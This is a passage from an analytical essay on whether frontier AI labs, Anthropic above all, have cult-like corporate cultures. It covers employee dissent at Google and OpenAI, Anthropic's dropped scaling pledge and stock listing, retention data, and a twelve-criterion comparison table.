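The venture capitalist Bill Gurley thinks Anthropic's mission has already become an excuse. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* quotes him as writing that having a "virtuous" mission means "you can rationalize all types of behaviors". He was accusing Anthropic of promoting regulation to hold back competitors. Brad Carson, who runs a political nonprofit that Anthropic supports, replied that most of the critics can't match Anthropic's success. Neither man is neutral. Lobbying for a rule that helps one's own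 company isn't wrongdoing if the lobbyist is honest about it, and a rule can be good for both Anthropic and the public.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei includes AI companies among the groups that could misuse powerful AI to take control, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. He doesn't claim that good intentions make them safe. His employees have therefore heard the objection to the "capes" argument from their own chief executive.

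Employees may not all be devoted enough to be tempted by the argument. Amodei is reportedly worried that new hires aren't there for the mission (Landymore, 2026). If he's right, overidentification is less likely to be widespread at Anthropic. But the research on self-interest suggests that a company full of people who joined for the shares could have more wrongdoing, even if it looked less like a cult.

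This argument is about what could happen. The studies found a weak tendency among employees in general, and they don't establish that anyone at an AI lab has lied or hidden a danger out of devotion to the lab. For example, OpenAI's exit agreements protected the company by keeping former employees quiet, but they don't show whether the people who wrote them were devoted to the mission, worried about the share price, or simply doing thorough legal work. To attribute the agreements to identification with the company, an investigator would need evidence of what those people were thinking, or a comparison with less devoted colleagues who had faced the same choice.

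### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The same problem arises with the best-known display of loyalty at any AI lab. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back.

Signing the letter was not unethical. Employees are free to threaten to resign, and the board had hardly explained its decision, so someone who cared only about the mission could have signed in good conscience. But the letter shows how differently the two sides saw the relationship between the mission and the company. The employees complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and offered this as a sign that the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI. Yet the directors ran a nonprofit whose stated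 duty was to humanity, and under that duty they could at least have considered letting the company be destroyed.

Identification with OpenAI could explain why so many employees found the board's remark outrageous. It explains their threat to leave less well, because people who define themselves by a company don't usually threaten to leave it en masse. The employees may have identified more with Altman, or with one another. They may also have been bluffing, since Business Insider later reported that hardly anyone had wanted to work at Microsoft.

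Employees could also have signed for financial reasons, since the share sale they were waiting for would probably have collapsed along with the company. Peer pressure could have played a part too. According to Business Insider, longtime employees phoned colleagues late at night to urge them to sign. Even Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, signed, so a signature is poor evidence of devotion to Altman.

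It would be useful to know whether employees with no shares to sell signed as quickly as those with millions of dollars at stake, and whether people signed before or after most of their team had. Comparing the signers with the others would reveal little, because nearly everyone signed. A secret ballot would have removed much of the peer pressure, but not the financial incentive to sign.

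## When a company departs from its stated values: Google and the AI labs

In their letter, OpenAI's employees criticized the board's view of what the mission allowed. A company that states its values gives employees a standard for judging management. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* found that more than 80% of nearly 700 large companies had published their values, and that the companies' practices often conflicted with those values. Guiso and his co-authors found that proclaimed values appeared irrelevant to performance, but such values can still matter a great deal to employees who took the job because of them.

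### How values backfired at an advertising agency

*When values backfire*, a 2006 article by Sandra Cha and Amy Edmondson, describes a small advertising agency they called Maverick. Its chief executive preached openness, diversity, unpretentiousness, community and a lack of hierarchy, according to Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a website about managing law firms. The researchers had come to study creativity in teams, but people kept bringing up values in the interviews. Many employees said the values were the best thing about the agency, and the worst thing was that the chief executive broke them.

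Often the chief executive had broken only the employees' version of the agency's values. Cha and Edmondson call it "value expansion" when employees add their own meanings to a company's values. An employee told that the agency is a community may decide that a community doesn't give people bad performance reviews, or that its leader shouldn't make decisions alone. When four longtime employees became shareholders, a resentful colleague complained that the chief executive had founded the agency without hierarchy. Management said the agency had never worked that way, CFO reports. *When Company Values Backfire* (Edmondson and Cha, 2002) reports that staff also thought he had decided to expand the agency out of greed.

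In Cha and Edmondson's model, an employee sees a decision that seems harmful, compares it with their own expanded version of a value, and looks for an explanation. Employees at Maverick concluded that the chief executive was being hypocritical "without considering that he might have alternative, legitimate explanations" (quoted in Leaderonomics' *Why Your Values Are Key To Your Leadership*, 2018). Their enthusiasm then gave way to disappointment, anger and distrust, a change the researchers call disenchantment. Employees seldom took these complaints to the chief executive, so he was unlikely to find out.

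The study covers only one small firm, so it can't show how often values backfire. It may also be slightly too favorable to the boss, because growing an agency usually makes its owner richer, and employees who noticed this weren't necessarily misreading him. The researchers advise leaders to define their values and invite honest feedback. That should help when employees have misunderstood a value, but not when the leader has stopped following it.

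### "Don't be evil"

Google's best-known value was even easier to expand than Maverick's. Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, suggested "Don't be evil" at a meeting about company values around 2000. He later said he had wanted something that would be hard to remove once adopted. It was also a dig at competitors he thought were exploiting their users.

When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, included the phrase "Don't be evil" in a letter to investors. They wrote that Google would do better in the long term as "a company that does good things for the world", even if it gave up some short-term gains. Their examples were modest, mainly that nobody could pay for a better place in the search results and that Google would label advertisements clearly. But an engineer who read the letter could reasonably think it also ruled out work on weapons.

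*Burning Man at Google* (Turner, 2009) described a company where work and social life had merged. Photographs of Burning Man, an annual festival of art and temporary community in the Nevada desert, covered the lobby walls at Google's headquarters. Page and Brin went to the festival regularly, and hired Eric Schmidt as chief executive partly because he went too. Volunteer teams at the festival build large artworks, offer them as gifts and earn a reputation for them. Google organized some of its engineering in a similar way. Engineers were supposed to spend 20% of their time on projects they chose, and after the September 11 attacks one of them, Krishna Bharat, wrote a script to collect news stories. He emailed it to his colleagues in case they found it useful, and the company turned it into Google News.

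Fred Turner, a communication scholar at Stanford, thought "Don't be evil" encouraged employees to see their personal mission and the company's as the same. This is an unusually pleasant form of normative control. But he pointed out that this way of working hadn't reduced managers' power to hire and fire. Google's engineers had good reason to feel like members of a community with a say in what it made, though legally they were employees.

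For years Google's code of conduct opened with the phrase "Don't be evil". In spring 2018 the company removed it from the opening but kept it in the last line, alongside a request that employees speak up about anything they think isn't right. People often say, incorrectly, that Google dropped the phrase altogether. Thousands of employees were already speaking up by the time of the change.

### Maven, Dragonfly and the walkout

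In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. After word spread inside the company, several thousand employees signed a letter that cited the motto and told Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google answered that the system only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. He also said Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

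In August 2018 the Intercept revealed that Google was building Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would hide whatever the government censored. Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, so the project seemed to reverse a decision that many employees were proud of. Few of them had known about the project. About 1,400 signed a letter saying they lacked the information they needed to make ethical decisions about their work. Pichai argued that a censored search engine could still give Chinese users better information on subjects such as cancer treatment. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

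The largest protest was over Google's handling of sexual misconduct. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, who created the Android phone software, $90 million when he left, although it had found an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. On November 1 about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out. They wanted Google to end forced arbitration, which keeps employees' disputes out of court, and to put an employee representative on the board. Google ended forced arbitration for its employees within months but never added the representative.

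### What the protests changed

Employees stopped Google's work on Maven, helped end Dragonfly and won the right to take the company to court, but they didn't gain a say in the next contract. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the military's.

Google also became less tolerant of protest. In November 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in the protests, saying they had broken its data security rules. Federal labor prosecutors later accused it of firing activists illegally. Three of the four sued in 2021, arguing that "Don't be evil" was part of their employment contract and that Google had fired them for following it.

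In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Maven protesters had won that pledge less than seven years earlier. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. That's a serious argument, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed many people's minds about military technology since 2018. But Hassabis had reportedly sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody use its work for military purposes.

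### Devotion that leads to protest, and growth that weakens it

Google's protests count against the view that an intense mission mainly makes people obedient. Many protesters had believed what the company told them about itself and were angry when it acted otherwise, much as zookeepers with a calling were angry with their zoos. A company without such a mission, such as an office paper supplier, could sign a Pentagon contract without thousands of its employees objecting.

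The job market mattered too. In 2018 a Google engineer could find another good job within weeks. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 and fired employees over Nimbus the next year. An employee in 2025 might have been just as unhappy about weapons as one in 2018 but had more reason to keep quiet.

Google's culture also weakened without becoming anything like a cult. The company had about 3,000 employees at the end of 2004, and its parent, Alphabet, had more than 180,000 twenty years later. Most of them joined a rich and famous company long after the founders' letter. In his 2024 message, Pichai asked employees to care less about what Google stood for, whereas a cult leader would be unlikely to tell followers that their group is only a business. In an interview reprinted as Machine Design's *Burning Man and Silicon Valley’s Tech Culture*, Turner says he would now want to study how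 systems designed for utopian ends "lose their political mojo". Growth, shareholders and competition are probably enough to explain that loss at Google.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI has changed its corporate structure, a bigger step than changing a motto. It began as a nonprofit that promised to do research free from any need to make money. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary to raise capital, capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit in control. It said, correctly, that computing cost far more than donors would give. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the subsidiary.

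In a brief filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, twelve former employees objected to the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. They said OpenAI's leaders had cited that control to recruit people, including them. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. The attorneys general could have blocked the plan, so they probably had more influence than the former employees.

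Under the structure OpenAI adopted that October, the nonprofit owned about 26% of the company and appointed its directors, but profit was no longer capped. The nonprofit also committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. That commitment doesn't show that the nonprofit would ever overrule the company, since nearly all the same people sat on both boards. In 2023, most of the directors who had tried to use their control lost their seats within days.

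CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's own AI company, xAI, had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training of more capable models to stronger safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company blamed competition and a lack of regulation. Its argument is reasonable if, as it believes, a careful lab has to stay at the frontier.

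But the pledge was worth having because of competition. A company needs a promise to stop only if stopping would put it at a disadvantage, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that the company said the non-binding framework replacing the pledge "can and will change". Still, Anthropic openly announced that it was replacing the pledge, which was better than keeping a promise on paper that it no longer meant to honor. Cha and Edmondson allow for such cases. In remarks that Adam Smith, Esq. quotes, they say hypocrisy may be unavoidable for leaders because rapid change makes earlier promises very hard to keep.

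In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August, describes a longer drift. By this account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh writes that people who trust Anthropic more than its competitors can see each compromise that keeps it ahead as altruistic, and that this gives them a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, since a kinder view would weaken the case for racing it.

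Zarkesh fully recognized this motivated reasoning only after leaving, and may now have reasons to see the company's faults more clearly than its merits. But Anthropic's prospectus supports part of Zarkesh's account. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan and tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI.

The letter doesn't fit Cha and Edmondson's model very well. Staff at Maverick assumed their boss was a hypocrite, while Zarkesh thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world and that Anthropic's decisions were difficult. Someone can consider all the legitimate explanations for a company's conduct, accept several of them and still conclude that it is doing harm.

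### Growth, the listing and the loss of old allies

Anthropic had roughly 2,500 employees in late 2025 and 5,300 a year later, according to Dubach and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so more than half its staff have been there for about a year or less. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Google grew almost as fast in 2005, the year after its IPO.

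The stock market listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion. Employees' combined shares are worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits.

Outside shareholders can't easily force the founders to do anything, because the founders hold so many votes. Employees' own wealth could matter more. All seven founders, with the agreement of a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust that appoints most of the board, so founders and employees can together overrule it. By Tallarita's account, the people who could remove this safeguard include those with the most to gain from doing so. He imagines founders and employees joining forces against the trust if its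 directors wanted to hold back a model for a couple of months of extra tests.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit and the public good but have a lot of room to decide how. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes this status as more important than OpenAI's foundation or Google's motto, and says it could lead some investors to value the shares less.

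Some of the company's old allies had turned against it by the time of the listing. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on self-improving AI, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and wants to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

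Value expansion may explain some of the anger. Anthropic's founders always intended to build powerful AI carefully, but some of their allies may have taken "safety" to mean building it slowly or not at all. However, critics are right that the company has changed, since it once didn't want to speed up frontier AI development.

### What Anthropic paid to keep its word

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to loosen its terms for military use of Claude. The terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with other military contractors. Dubach reports that on March 26 a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting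 Anthropic's limits, a year after Google abandoned its own pledge. OpenAI quickly made a deal with the Pentagon and said the deal contained similar protections.

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its values than anything its leaders have written, because the company could have avoided the dispute by changing a contract. The limits were narrow, since it was willing to do most other military work, and the dispute brought it admiring publicity. But when it refused, it couldn't have counted on the publicity or on winning in court.

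Anthropic also gave something up when it delayed training in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained its next model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Zarkesh says the company also moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and gives it a great deal of credit for this. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the listing, shortly after legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure might discourage a public company from making safety decisions that could hurt its share price.

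Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Six weeks is almost nothing by that standard, but it matters more as evidence that Anthropic will risk falling behind competitors for its principles, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

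At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. This is close to the pledge the company dropped in February, but it is now the chief executive's word instead of a written policy. Employees can hold him to it, as Google's engineers tried to do with "Don't be evil". Google gave up Maven, a contract reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Anthropic has already given up more than that, but it hasn't yet had to choose between keeping Amodei's promise and letting OpenAI take a long lead.

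## Whether frontier AI labs meet the definitions of a corporate cult

Within about a week of Anthropic's stock market listing, a British magazine and a Chinese-language newspaper both compared the company to a cult. In the magazine, d'Ancona called Anthropic's story a parable of "hubris presenting itself as morality" and wrote that its staff's collective presumption had led them to cult-like and even openly religious places. This complaint is mostly about self-righteousness, which is also common in political parties.

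The newspaper *Sing Tao* (2026) drew on the *Washington Post*'s investigation and had more specific grounds. It reported that Anthropic sent candidates two of Dario Amodei's essays before the culture interview and then questioned them about his ideas. It also suggested a commercial motive, since employees who think they are saving humanity are harder to poach with higher pay than those who joined for the money.

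Some critics apply the word "cult" to anyone who worries about AI. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, wrote that "AI risk" had turned into a cult. In 2013, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman used similar language approvingly when he wrote that the most successful founders are on a mission to create something closer to a religion.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz rejects the comparison to religion. He thinks people who call warnings about AI religious are matching superficial patterns instead of answering the argument. He criticizes Amodei, among others, for accusing people of sounding religious about AI, and finds the accusation ironic coming from the head of a company named Anthropic.

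Lab staff have mostly answered the cult charge indirectly. At the listing, as Nolan reports, Daniela Amodei joked that some people might call Anthropic weird and that many had. A better answer is that Evan Hubinger gave his frightening estimate of the risk under his own name and still leads a safety team there. The State of AI pointed out that his estimate would contradict the company's filing if the filing played the danger down.

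### Twelve criteria

People on both sides seldom say what evidence would change their minds. The table below lists such evidence for three definitions. Managers use Collins and Porras's definition as praise, critics use the one Tourish and Pinnington borrowed, and the third comes from cult researchers such as Lifton and Lalich.

| Definition | Criterion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
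| Managers' | Fervent ideology | Staff say in private that they work there for the mission | They mostly mention pay or interesting problems |
| Managers' | Indoctrination | All staff regularly attend sessions on the company's view of the world | Training covers only tools and rules |
| Managers' | Tightness of fit | Competent people lose jobs or offers over their beliefs | The company hires and promotes known skeptics |
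| Managers' | Elitism | Staff think nobody else can be trusted with the work | Staff say some rivals would do it just as well |
| Critics' | Excessive devotion | Staff defend a leader or idea against strong evidence | Staff criticize it openly or resign over it |
| Critics' | Manipulation or coercion | The company hides important terms or makes threats | Recruits know the terms before they join |
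| Critics' | Harm to members | Staff fall ill or lose family ties unusually often | They do so no more often than at similar firms |
| Cult researchers' | Unchallengeable leader | Criticizing the leader personally is dangerous | The leader loses arguments or hands over power calmly |
| Cult researchers' | Belief closed to correction | Staff can't say what would prove the belief wrong | The company sets a test in advance and abides by it |
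| Cult researchers' | Deception | The company tells insiders one thing and outsiders another | Independent checks match its public statements |
| Cult researchers' | Punishment for doubt | Doubters lose work, pay or standing | Doubters stay and advance |
| Cult researchers' | Heavy losses on leaving | Leavers lose money, friends or a career | They keep their shares and friends and find good jobs |

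The critics' definition also covers harm to the wider community. The table omits this criterion because a company can cause such harm without resembling a cult, for example when its chemical plant pollutes a river.

In the grades below, "documented" means that company records, court papers or named people indicate that a lab meets the criterion, and little contradicts them. "Reported anonymously" means that the evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources. "Mixed" means that there is credible evidence on both sides. "Absent" means only that good public evidence is lacking. Journalists have written much more about life inside Anthropic and OpenAI than inside xAI, so some of xAI's grades may reflect a lack of coverage.

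| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fervent ideology | Documented | Mixed | Mixed | Absent | Absent |
| Indoctrination | Documented | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tightness of fit | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Elitism | Documented | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Excessive devotion | Mixed | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
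| Manipulation or coercion | Mixed | Documented until 2024 | Absent | Reported anonymously | Absent |
| Harm to members | Reported anonymously | Reported anonymously | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Unchallengeable leader | Mixed | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Documented at Musk's other companies |
| Belief closed to correction | Mixed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deception | Mixed | Mixed | Reported anonymously | Absent | Absent |
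| Punishment for doubt | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed, at Google | Documented outside AI | Documented at SpaceX |
| Heavy losses on leaving | Mixed | Documented until 2024, now mixed | Mixed | Absent | Mixed |

Anthropic fits the managers' definition of a corporate cult well, and might have made a good example for Collins and Porras's book. It is less clear whether Anthropic meets their criterion of tightness of fit. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026) reports that an interviewer can reject a candidate on culture alone, but also that candidates gain a lot of credit for challenging the company with good reasons.

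No lab clearly meets the cult researchers' definition, and the most worrying features occur at different companies. The evidence of shared belief is strongest at Anthropic, while the evidence of punishing critics is strongest at Elon Musk's companies. But all of Musk's co-founders at xAI left within about three years, which does not suggest devotion. At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis gave up daily control in August 2026, when he became chairman and handed operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu. A lab that combined Anthropic's shared belief with Musk's treatment of critics would be much closer to what Lifton and Lalich described.

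### What employees lose by leaving

AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, which vest, or become the employee's property, gradually. New employees at technology companies normally own none until they have worked for a year. OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), and xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports OpenAI's reason: new employees could then take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had any shares. The change also means that employees risk less money if they contradict a manager in their first few months. Anthropic still had a six-month wait when Jacob Coxon left.

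Share grants usually vest over several years, so an employee who resigns with half of a $20 million grant unvested gives up $10 million. 凤凰网's *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026) relays a claim that some Anthropic staff feel stuck for this reason and that others complain about management in private channels. The claim comes from Brian Roemmele, a technology blogger who credits an anonymous investor, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

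Great wealth can also make leaving easier. By d'Ancona's figures, about 600 Anthropic employees who weren't founders each held more than $100 million in shares at the first day's opening price. Even after the share price later fell, they could afford to resign on principle or be fired.

Google DeepMind's barriers to leaving are unusual because its headquarters are in London. California bans non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor, but British courts will enforce reasonable ones. TechSpot reports that staff working on the Gemini models often face six-month restrictions, while senior researchers may face a year, and that some receive full pay during this time. Google defends these terms as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). An AI researcher could return from a year away to find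 much of their knowledge out of date, so even a paid restriction can be a heavier penalty than it would be in most jobs.

The social consequences of leaving are harder to estimate. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. For them, turning against the company could once have meant falling out with most of their friends. But some of those friends now think Anthropic is dangerous, so an employee might lose friends by staying.

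Leaving a lab doesn't seem to ruin anyone's career. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI in public and went straight to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, now runs the AI Futures Project. But both were already well known, and other employers might be more nervous about hiring a junior engineer who criticized a lab when leaving.

### Who stays and where leavers go

Analysts have counted how many people stay at the labs, but haven't been able to establish why. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated how many employees were still at each lab two years after joining. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the research company Zeki on how many researchers and engineers joined each lab for every one who left.

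| Lab | Still there after two years | Joiners for each leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in the first column is tiny. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was small. If Anthropic hired 150 people in that time, three more departures would have closed the gap. DeepMind's non-compete clauses may also have kept some people from leaving.

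The second column mostly measures growth. Suppose two labs with 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, but one hires 2,000 and the other hires 200. The first has 20 joiners for each leaver and the second has two, even though the same number left. Zeki also found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Together with the ratios, those rates imply that staff who left in a year made up roughly 4% of average research and engineering headcount at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI. These estimates are crude because the growth rates cover several years and the ratios only one. For comparison, SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts annual attrition among engineers at about 9%.

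Anthropic's employees therefore seem to leave unusually rarely. Devotion could explain this, but so could good management, or shares that everyone expected to be very valuable after the listing. Low turnover is also not a reliable sign of a cult. In the 1980s the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, and found that most people who joined left within about two years.

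Movement between labs is more informative. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic (including John Jumper), 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Unlike Lalich's cult members, these people could imagine working elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic therefore regularly hires people who learned their habits somewhere else, which March's model suggests is healthy.

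However, all these companies are building the same technology. A researcher who thinks a competitor would be more careful can easily move there, but one who thinks nobody should build superintelligence has few well-paid jobs to move to.

### Staff surveys and safety ratings

A good survey of employees would answer many of these questions, but none of the five labs seems to publish one about speaking up. They could, as Google has already done research of this kind. Its Project Aristotle studied about 180 of its teams in the 2010s and concluded that psychological safety mattered more to their success than who was on them. Reviews on public sites are a poor substitute because self-selection and the halo effect distort them.

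Independent ratings mostly cover companies' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria, adapted partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%.

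Some of the criteria directly concern dissent. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that a lab needs auditors who are isolated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. Stelling and colleagues, whose test is based on that framework, scored seven of the twelve companies zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like a senior executive responsible for risk.

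Anthropic, the lab that people most often call a cult, also had the strongest written safeguards. The two are compatible, because a company can have an excellent procedure for raising concerns and a culture in which nobody wants to use it. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match what companies do, and Anthropic has since dropped an important one. The Future of Life Institute's broader index in July 2025 put the labs in a similar order, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. An outsider can't learn from either rating whether a junior researcher feels able to contradict Amodei.

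### From strong cultures to unsafe decisions

The main worry about the labs doesn't depend on the word "cult". It rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Frontier labs have strong cultures.
2. Strong cultures suppress dissent.
3. Suppressed dissent distorts decisions about safety.

If each of the three premises has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. The conclusion could still be true if a premise is false, because competition alone might distort safety decisions at a lab where everyone speaks freely.

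The first premise is plausible for Anthropic and much less so for Meta or xAI. Even at Anthropic, nobody seems to have measured how much staff agree and how strongly they feel about it, the way Chatman and colleagues did at other technology firms. The culture also shows signs of becoming more ordinary. Landymore wrote that Amodei reportedly worries that new hires aren't there for the mission. SignalFire found that the frontier labs' organization charts increasingly resemble those of big technology companies, and that 9.2% of the labs' employees work in recruiting and other human resources roles. A company of 5,300 people with a large human resources department can still have a strong culture, but it will have more trouble keeping one.

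The third premise has good support from other industries. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) reviews disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argues that people usually knew about the dangers beforehand but their organizations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. For example, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed. This evidence supports the premise only in part. If someone had already reported the danger, more employees speaking up would have helped only if managers were willing to listen. There is also no public case yet of a lab releasing a dangerous model because its employees were too devoted to object.

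The second premise, that strong cultures generally suppress dissent, is the weakest because the evidence is mixed. Employees who identify with their organization tend to speak up more, committed nurses were less likely to stay silent, and idealistic employees at Google organized the largest protests in the company's history. At Nokia, managers hid bad news even though the company had no great mission.

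A narrower premise, that a strong culture discourages objections only to its central beliefs, is more believable. It fits what Coxon and Vendrov described, but two former employees' accounts aren't enough to establish it, and both did eventually raise their doubts.

### The comparison-group problem

A teaching hospital would meet many of the twelve criteria. It has a fervent mission, a long and exhausting induction, very selective hiring and a strong sense that outsiders don't understand the work. Junior doctors sometimes get ill from overwork, and quitting means losing years of training. An army unit would meet more of the criteria, and a startup with an admired founder might meet about as many as the hospital.

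A feature is good evidence that a company is cult-like only if ordinary companies seldom have it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of cult-like companies and 50% of ordinary ones have a founder who gives regular talks about the future. Learning about the talks should then multiply the odds that a company is cult-like by only 1.2. If 60% of cult-like companies but only 5% of ordinary ones fire people for doubting the mission, proof of such a firing should multiply the odds by 12. Journalists write a lot about talks, nicknames and odd interview questions, which are easy to find out about but would barely change the odds.

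Kroll and colleagues argue that the preconditions of disaster, including cultures of "no bad news" and permanent rush, are widespread in information technology. This further weakens the case that the labs are special. On this view, a lab could be dangerous because it resembles other technology companies, and its unusual beliefs might even make it a little safer. Kroll and colleagues would probably not accept that last suggestion, because they reject the focus on existential risk as a distraction from harms that AI systems already cause.

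The testimony also has limitations. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people about a company of 5,300. According to Slashdot's extract, its sources asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation, which could mean that the company is frightening or that they had signed confidentiality agreements. Former employees may dwell on their reasons for leaving. Vendrov says he chose his stories partly because they didn't break the spirit of the agreements he had signed, so readers can't know what he left out. Current employees are no more representative, because they chose to stay and most own shares. The former employees' complaints would be much more convincing if they matched those of staff who had no plans to leave.

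High pay could explain much of what looks like devotion, even at Anthropic, the usual counterexample. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic kept its people although Amodei wasn't willing to match Meta's enormous salaries. But an employee who turned Meta down in 2025 kept shares that later rose many times over, so refusing Meta's offer was probably the better investment. A clearer test will come when Anthropic's staff can freely sell their shares. If those who already have more money than they could spend keep working 70-hour weeks, something other than money must be keeping them there.

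*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they rejected why they did so. Candid feedback may help those companies, but the practice also resembles the small commitments that O'Reilly found in both cults and businesses, because someone who has told OpenAI that they chose Anthropic on principle will find it harder to admit later that the shares attracted them.

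None of this determines whether the labs are right about AI. The Pythagoreans revered their founder and kept secrets, and their geometry was still sound. If a critic proved that Anthropic met all twelve criteria, its employees' agreement would be poor evidence that AI is dangerous. The critic would still have to answer the arguments that it is, and explain why many researchers who have never worked there are also frightened.

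### A study that could settle more of this

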